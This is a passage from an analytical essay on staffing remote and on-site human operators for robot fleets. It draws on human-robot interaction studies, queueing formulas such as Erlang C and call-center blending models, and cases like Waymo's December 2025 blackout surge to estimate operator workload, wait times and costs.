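Such a test would be fair because the staffing would be identical. Each specialist is responsible for all twelve robots, but two specialists are on watch, so there are only six robots per person. The researchers would also need to record hours of work, because they define human efficiency as improvement per unit of labour and time but count only recoveries in the comparison.

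### The cost of switching

A 2018 review, *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, gives some support to the argument about switching, linking repeated task switching with significantly slower responses and more errors. However, the teleoperator in *HELP* still switches constantly from one robot to another, usually at someone else's request.

Being told which robot to help may itself impair an operator's performance. *Task switching and single vs multiple alarms* describes two experiments in which people looked after several robots. Some saw alarms for every robot in trouble, while others got one alarm at a time, either in order of arrival or with the quickest repair first. When the system directed people's attention, they did worse than the researchers had predicted, possibly because they had not chosen to switch. Lewis, Chien and colleagues (2014) had earlier suggested the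 same explanation in *Task switching and cognitively compatible guidance for control of multiple robots*, where they reanalysed experiments in which advice about which robot to help next did not improve performance, even though the recommended strategy was better.

An employer could reduce this problem by letting the teleoperator choose among the waiting robots. HELP's teleoperator already uses a web page to select which robot receives commands, so this would be a small change.

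A few experiments come closer to comparing specialists with generalists. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had 48 people search for simulated explosives, alone or in pairs. The harder version had six robots that looked for bombs indoors and needed close control, and eight that cleared mines outdoors and searched mostly by themselves. Nobody assigned roles, but one partner often concentrated on mines and the other on bombs. Pairs who divided the mine-clearing robots less equally found far more mines (a correlation of 0.89), but there was no similar pattern for bombs.

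The result for mines is weaker than it looks. The researchers measured specialisation by how many more mine-clearing robots one partner controlled than the other, so a pair who mostly ignored those robots would score low on specialisation and also find few mines. The partner who found more mines in each pair averaged 26, while people working alone averaged 28 and had to look for bombs as well. These counts may have been near a ceiling, since the last mines were the hardest to find. Working in pairs did reduce mental effort and time pressure, but each pair shared the same number of robots that one person handled alone.

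Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010) report a larger difference in *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*. People who both directed twelve simulated robots and looked for disaster victims found half as many victims as people who only looked while the robots followed ready-made paths. In a team of specialists, however, a second person would have to direct the robots, so the pair would find about as many victims per person as someone doing both jobs.

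Two generalists could also divide the robots between them. *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009) found that people doing the whole job performed better with eight robots than with twelve, so two generalists with fewer robots each might beat two specialists sharing twelve. *Teams organization and performance in multi-human/multi-robot teams* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2010) found an advantage for pairs who shared authority over all their robots. These experiments give an employer a reason to limit switching, but they do not favour permanently separate roles.

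### Knowing when to leave a robot alone

The case for an experienced watcher is stronger. The tunnel experiment by Jiang and colleagues had 27 participants: 11 novices, 11 people with intermediate knowledge of robotics and five experienced operators. Each supervised four missions in which a robot tried to explore as much of a tunnel as possible within a time limit. Everyone watched the same recorded run and could intervene once per mission by marking a place for the robot to go. The researchers then continued the simulation to see how much ground the robot covered.

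Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced operators, usually in response to an obvious sign such as the robot stopping near a wall. Experienced operators gave the robot more time to free itself. They also tended to send it away from the obstacle, whereas novices and intermediates often pointed it in an unhelpful direction. In one mission, these two groups sent it into a narrow tunnel without recognising the difficulty.

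Robots covered more ground with help from experienced or intermediate operators than alone. Help from novices made no significant difference overall and sometimes made things worse. In one of the four missions, the robot did better without human help. The novices did not seem to realise how little they helped. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, about the same as experienced operators (6.8) and well above intermediates (4.2).

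Patience would be particularly useful for a floor operator in HELP. After the first round of training, the robots could correct many of their own mistakes, and the average successful attempt on the refrigerator task took 85 seconds, up from 72. A floor operator who called for help at every slip would waste the teleoperator's time and interrupt recoveries that were about to succeed.

The tunnel experiment also gives slight support for teaching the two jobs to different people. Intermediate operators waited about as long as experienced ones but often chose a worse direction, so knowing when to intervene and knowing what to do may be separate skills. However, the experienced operators had used the simulator for one to five years and had presumably learned from controlling the robot as well as watching it. A floor operator who never drives may not develop the same judgement.

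The experiment had only five experienced operators. The statistical analysis also treats each person's four missions as if four different people had done them, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. Operators could intervene only once, so the experiment does not show how they would have corrected a bad decision.

### When failures become rare

As in Manila, the fallback duty itself gives HELP's teleoperators plenty of practice. The seven rounds of training used 1,627 recoveries, each from a real failure or something close to one.

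Some robots need much less help even while they are learning. *Reverse to Advance* estimates that a specialist looking after ten of its robots would be idle for most of the shift. HELP's teleoperator would also become mostly idle as the robots improved. Suppose each of the twelve robots makes an attempt every three minutes and every failure leads to one call.

| Success rate | Calls per hour | Average time between calls |
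|---|---|---|
| 20% | 192 | 19 seconds |
| 80% | 48 | 75 seconds |
| 95% | 12 | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 2.4 | 25 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.24 | Just over 4 hours |

At the start, one teleoperator could not answer every call, so the floor operator would have to choose the most useful ones. The pace would be comfortable at 95 per cent, but at 99.9 per cent the teleoperator might get two calls in a shift, and months of training would go mostly unused.

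Pooling could solve this for the teleoperator, who can work from anywhere with a good connection. If 50 such sites shared one teleoperator, calls would again come about every five minutes, though the employer would need others on watch for simultaneous calls. The floor operator can't cover 50 sites because somebody has to be on site to move the objects.

While the robots are still in training, the floor operator is busy. At the same pace, twelve robots together need a reset every 15 seconds, whether they succeed or fail. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes a project that removed the teleoperator from the later stages of training. After people had demonstrated the tasks and corrected the robots' early mistakes, the robots learned from their own successful attempts. Operators only labelled each attempt as a success or failure, watched for danger and reset the scenes.

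The robots reached success rates of 93.3 to 99.2 per cent on five tasks. Six human teleoperators averaged about 81 per cent on the same tasks, so there was little reason to have them handle routine attempts to improve quality. But people on the floor still had to label and reset every attempt, and during one day's training 96 robots finished about 24 attempts a minute.

A robot in a shop or warehouse doesn't need someone to put everything back after each successful task, because customers take the drinks and new boxes arrive on the packing line. A floor operator kept on there would mainly watch robots that seldom failed. Like the teleoperator, the floor operator would have little to do, but would be worse off because the teleoperator can at least wait for an alert.

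The model that predicts takeovers could do much of this watching. *HELP* trains it on the moments when the floor operator pressed the key, so the operator gradually teaches the software part of the job. But the paper doesn't report how accurate the model is, and someone would still have to catch the failures it missed. That is very close to the task people did so badly at first in the 1996 cockpit experiment. A bored operator who pressed the key late would also train the software to raise the alert late.

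An employer could instead teach floor operators to drive the robots as the resets disappear. These operators would already know how the robots fail, and could then take turns as teleoperator for a larger group of sites. This would combine the two specialised roles into one job, but each floor operator would need the weeks or months of training that the HELP researchers wanted to limit to one person.

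## What blending costs in robots per operator

When calls are rare, operators on watch often have enough spare time to take on routine work without covering fewer robots. The number of robots per person on the payroll may still fall sharply, but this costs money only if the employer would not have paid for the routine work anyway.

### How much work the calls create

Fallback load is the amount of work that a fleet's calls create, measured in people:

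fallback load = robots × calls per robot-hour × handling time in hours

A load of 1 would keep one person busy all the time. *Reverse to Advance* uses a version of this formula to estimate that ten robots would keep one operator busy 8.5 to 30.8 per cent of the time. On the least demanding task, one robot needed 21 seconds of help in 2,472 seconds, so ten robots would need 210 seconds of help in the same period, or 8.5 per cent of the operator's time.

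These averages don't account for simultaneous calls. If calls came at random, more than a quarter of those on the most demanding task would come while the operator was already helping another robot. The researchers suggest staggering the robots' work and pausing only the robot that is waiting for help, but they have not tested this.

A hypothetical warehouse company has 500 robots. Each robot calls for help once every 100 hours, and each call takes three minutes. The company therefore gets five calls an hour, which take 15 minutes in total, so the fallback load is 0.25, or a quarter of one person's time. The company puts two people on watch in case one is busy when a robot calls. Each person is busy 12.5 per cent of the time and gets a call every 24 minutes on average.

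Outsiders can rarely do this calculation for a real company, because all seven firms questioned by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey kept their call rates secret. But staffing figures limit how much attention agents can give each car. Waymo has 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars (Waymo, 2026), so they can give at most 1.4 minutes of attention per car per hour.

### How often a call has to wait

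A standard formula called Erlang C estimates how often callers find everyone busy. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) applies it to robots that would repair computers in space. The formula assumes that calls arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate, and that most calls are short while a few are much longer. It also assumes that calls wait in a single line and that any free person can take the next one. For two people and a fallback load of *a*, it simplifies to:

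share of calls that wait = a² ÷ (2 + a)

At a load of 0.25, 2.8 per cent of calls wait, or about one every seven hours. Those calls wait 1.7 minutes on average. With only one person on watch, a quarter of calls would wait, for an average of four minutes.

Operators often cannot take every kind of call. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, its agents can take only the kinds of request they are certified for. If each person in the example could take only half the calls, 12.5 per cent of calls would wait.

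Larger fleets need fewer people per robot. With 5,000 robots, the company would need seven people on watch instead of twenty, and only 1.5 per cent of calls would have to wait. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) also found that the best ratio of operators to trucks depends on the size of the fleet, its operating hours and how quickly trucks need service. A ratio that works at one company, such as ABB's 25 cranes per operator, may therefore be wrong for another.

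### Routine work between calls

The two people on watch have 105 free minutes an hour between them. Suppose the company fills this time with five-minute tasks that the two cannot interrupt. Levy and Yechiali (1975), in *Utilization of Idle Time in an M/G/1 Queueing System*, studied this kind of arrangement, in which a server with no customers leaves to do other work and returns after finishing it.

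A call that comes at a random moment will find a task half finished on average, so with one person on watch it waits 2.5 minutes for the task to end. With two people working independently, it waits for whichever finishes first, which takes about 1.7 minutes on average:

average wait = task length ÷ (people on watch + 1)

The true wait is slightly longer because another call is sometimes already in line. With one person, earlier calls add a minute, for a total of 3.5 minutes.

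This is probably worthwhile in a warehouse, where the robots lose about eight minutes an hour between them and the company gains 105 minutes of routine work. It would not be worthwhile for a car blocking a junction. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes a California law that gave robotaxi companies until July 2026 to provide a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a human within 30 seconds. If the robots' calls had to be answered within the same 30 seconds, 81 per cent would miss the limit while both operators were doing five-minute tasks, compared with 2 per cent if the operators were only waiting.

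Short tasks reduce the problem. In *Reverse to Advance*, demonstrations took between 19 and 63 seconds on average, depending on the task and on whether people recorded it forwards or in reverse. If two people each finished their current recording before answering, a robot would wait about 6 to 21 seconds on average. The company could also stagger the five-minute tasks so that someone finishes every 2.5 minutes, which would cut the average wait to 1.25 minutes.

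Waits are longer when task lengths are unpredictable, even if tasks still average five minutes, because a call is more likely to come during a long task than a short one. If task lengths varied as widely as the formula assumes call lengths do, the average wait with two people would be 2.5 minutes.

Call centers have a similar problem when agents who answer incoming calls also make outgoing ones. *A queueing model for call blending in call centers* (2003) shows that managers should assign outgoing calls only when the number of free agents exceeds a threshold. In the example, one person would start a routine task only if the other is free. About one call in eight would then wait, and the two people would be hands-on about 56 per cent of the time.

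Keeping one operator free takes half of a team of two but only a small share of a large team. *A Logarithmic Safety Staffing Rule for Contact Centers with Call Blending* proves that agents in a large center can be busy nearly all the time on average while almost always leaving some of them free. For example, if a team of 70 kept five people free, its operators would still be hands-on 93 per cent of the time on average.

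If the routine work can be interrupted, both people can do it and drop it as soon as a robot calls. The share of calls that have to wait then returns to about 3 per cent, but the routine work is disrupted instead. An employer with a policy like Aurora's, which limits distracting activities at the desk, would have to make an exception for such work.

An employer who can tolerate a wait of 1.7 minutes could instead give the same two people more robots and no routine work. They could cover 2,400 robots with the same average wait, and would spend 60 per cent of their time on rescues. That is within the planning limit of 60 to 70 per cent that *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* suggests, although a limit meant for repair robots may be too high for people. Rescues are also better practice than most routine work, but few companies have another 1,900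 robots available.

### Two on watch, two collecting data

Rotation avoids most of these waits. Suppose the company has four people on each shift, with two on watch and two recording demonstrations, and they swap every couple of hours. The people on watch do a quarter of one person's work between them, and the collectors are hands-on all the time:

hands-on share = (0.25 + 2) ÷ 4 = 56 per cent

If the collectors rested for 15 minutes in every hour, as Zhengzheng does in Beijing, the share would fall to 44 per cent.

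The company still has 250 robots per person on watch, but it now pays one person for every 125 robots on that shift instead of one for every 250.

| Arrangement | Hands-on time | Robots per person on watch | Robots per person on the shift's payroll | Calls that wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people wait for calls | 12.5% | 250 | 250 | 3% |
| Both do five-minute tasks without interruption | Nearly 100% | 250 | 250 | Nearly all |
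| One does such tasks while the other stays free | 56% | 250 | 250 | About 13% |
| Four people rotate | 56% | 250 | 125 | 3% |
| Two people cover 2,400 robots | 60% | 1,200 | 1,200 | 45% |

Rotation also leaves the time between calls on watch unchanged at 24 minutes. It shortens the time that people spend waiting, which may help their attention, but each person handles half as many rescues as when there were two people on the shift.

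A company needs more operators than desks because it has to cover more than one shift. Keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. The company would have about 60 robots per employee with two desks and about 30 with four.

News reports sometimes confuse the number of operators on duty with the number employed. KQED reported that Waymo "employs" 70 remote operators, but 70 is the number on duty at a time. If each operator works 40 hours a week, Waymo needs at least 294 to keep 70 on duty around the clock. That is about ten cars per operator employed, compared with 43 per operator on duty.

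### When the extra people are a real cost

Suppose the company already employs two full-time data collectors alongside its two operators. It is already paying four people per shift, or one for every 125 robots. Rotating them between the two jobs adds nobody to the payroll. It may still have drawbacks, because all four have to learn both jobs and the recordings will contain more people's habits.

If the company instead invents the data work to keep its operators alert, the two extra salaries are an added cost. At the $20 to $23 an hour that Tutor offered its robot operators, they would total $40 to $46 an hour, or 8 to 9 cents an hour per robot. That is less than 1 per cent of the $14 to $18 an hour that customers pay for one of Tutor's palletising robots. A company with only 50 robots would pay ten times as much per robot and might reasonably decide against it.

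Most cases probably lie in between. If the recordings are worth half of what they cost in wages, the company should count only the other half as the cost of keeping people in practice. That cost can change even when the job stays the same. For example, work that used to pay for itself would become an expense if cheap video replaced teleoperated demonstrations.

### When many robots stop at once

The extra people also provide a reserve. If 20 robots stop at once and need an hour of work between them, two people would take 30 minutes to clear them and four would take 15. If the two collectors first had to finish five-minute tasks, the four would take only about a minute longer, so being able to interrupt a task matters much less in a surge than on an ordinary call.

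A separate data team could help in this way only if its members knew how to do rescues and had access to the fleet. With rotation, the people recording demonstrations have both, because they were on watch a few hours earlier. An employer who already pays for both jobs therefore gets the reserve for little more than the cost of training.

The queueing formula does not account for surges because it assumes that calls are independent, but a single cause can stop many robots together. Suppose the example's five calls an hour all came at the same moment. The average load would still be 0.25, but two people could answer only two calls at once, so 60 per cent would wait instead of 3 per cent. With four people, 20 per cent would wait.

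Some systems produce groups of calls by design. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) consider a car that requests help before it reaches a difficult spot. A computer simulates several ways the scene could develop and sends each to a different person, so one car can occupy many people. The researchers developed a staffing method for such batches and found that remote centers would still be much more efficient than a safety driver in every car.

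Waymo had a surge in requests for human confirmation on December 20, 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from a person. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in streets that were already congested.

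San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. The Voice of San Francisco's account seems more accurate. It reports 1,593 stoppages among just over 800 cars that entered the affected area, so some cars must have stopped more than once. A dispatcher for the city's emergency line spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management, because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once. He thought the company should have suspended service earlier. Waymo has since improved its surge staffing, according to KQED, and is giving its cars more information about power cuts so they can proceed more decisively.

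The second remedy is likely to matter more in the largest surges. If all 500 robots in the example stopped, they would need 25 hours of work, or twelve and a half hours for two people and just over six for four. Doubling the staff is a good precaution against a blocked aisle but not against a failure of the whole fleet, which requires robots that send fewer requests for help or a way to restart many with one command.

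*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes the same problem on a national scale. It cites an estimate by Goodall that 19,072 remote operators working shifts could support all driving in the United States, assuming each car needs five minutes of help every 397 hours. An emergency that produced 147,000 requests at once would leave nearly eight for each operator, even if all of them were at work.

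### The price of ten minutes by hand

Returning a robot to manual control for ten minutes in every hour takes a sixth of the operator's time. Unlike data collection, it usually produces nothing extra, because the robot would have done the task anyway. The employer can recover some of the value of that time by recording the session for training.

If operators can hand the task back immediately when another robot calls, they remain on watch during those ten minutes, and the company needs no extra staff. If they can't, and the two people take turns, then for 20 minutes of every hour only one of them is available. About 10 per cent of calls would then have to wait, up from 3 per cent.

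The company would need the equivalent of 2.4 people on the shift to keep two on watch throughout. Robots per person on the payroll would fall from 250 to 208, and people would be hands-on 27 per cent of the time. A small company can't hire 0.4 of a person, but a supervisor could fill the gaps.

The cockpit experiments suggested that operators might need ten minutes in every thirty to stay attentive. That would take three people, or 167 robots per operator. If the company has no use for the recordings, this is still cheaper than the four-person rotation.

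### Getting back to an interrupted task

Psychologists measure how disruptive an interruption is partly by the resumption lag, the time a person takes to resume the original task after the interruption ends. In *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, interruptions added between 0.49 and 0.64 seconds to the next step, depending on where in the task they came. In *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning*, people took 4.2 seconds to resume a step-by-step procedure after long interruptions and 2.1 seconds after short ones.

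These delays would hardly affect the example. If both people do interruptible work, each gets about 2.5 calls an hour and would lose ten seconds an hour to a four-second lag per call. But the laboratory tasks were short and simple. A remote operator may have to put a headset back on and work out where the robot's arm is. If that takes a minute, the operator loses 2.5 minutes an hour, or 4 per cent of their time.

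Having to start again can waste more time than the lag. An operator who abandons a five-minute recording loses 2.5 minutes of work on average, so 2.5 calls an hour would waste about six minutes of every hour. With one-minute recordings, the hourly loss would be just over a minute.

Interruptions also affect quality. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* reviews evidence that people often forget to return to an interrupted task, and that they take longer and make more errors when they do return. An employer should probably discard interrupted recordings, since a robot trained on them may learn mistakes that nobody noticed.

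Blending reduces the number of robots per operator much more when operators watch the robots continuously. In *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions*, people tracked moving dots on a screen and resumed the task after a break. After 30 seconds away, they identified 2.53 dots correctly on average, when guessing would have given 2.08. An operator who returns to many camera feeds after a three-minute rescue may have to work out again what nearly every robot is doing.

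People who rotate back onto watch have the same difficulty, and a short overlap would help. Changing places every two hours with a ten-minute overlap would require about 8 per cent more watching time. Operators who only answer alerts have less to catch up on and may not need the overlap.

Robots also wait while an operator switches from routine work to help them. If this adds 30 seconds to each call, the fallback load rises only from 0.25 to 0.29, so the company needs no more staff. But each robot that calls for help stays stopped 30 seconds longer, which could matter a great deal on a public road.

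### Assumptions that change the answer

The example's figures are invented, and some affect the result much more than others. The table changes one figure at a time, with two people on watch in every row.

| Assumption changed | Fallback load | Calls that wait | How busy each person is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 3% | 12.5% |
| One call per robot every 10 hours | 2.5 | The line keeps growing | Always busy |
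| One call per robot every 1,000 hours | 0.025 | 0.03% | 1.25% |
| Each call takes 15 minutes | 1.25 | 48% | 62.5% |
| Calls come five at a time | 0.25 | At least 60% | 12.5% |

The call rate matters most because it determines whether operators have spare time. If robots called ten times as often, the company would need at least three people to keep up and about six to make waits uncommon. Those people would already be busy, as Telexistence's operators in Manila are. Longer calls have a similar effect, and calls are likely to take longer on average once an employer has automated the easy rescues.

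If each robot called only once every 1,000 hours, each person on watch would wait four hours between calls. One person could easily handle the average load, but 20 robots stopping at once would still need an hour of work. The company would therefore staff almost entirely for surges and pay people to wait most of the time, so giving them interruptible routine work would cost it very little.
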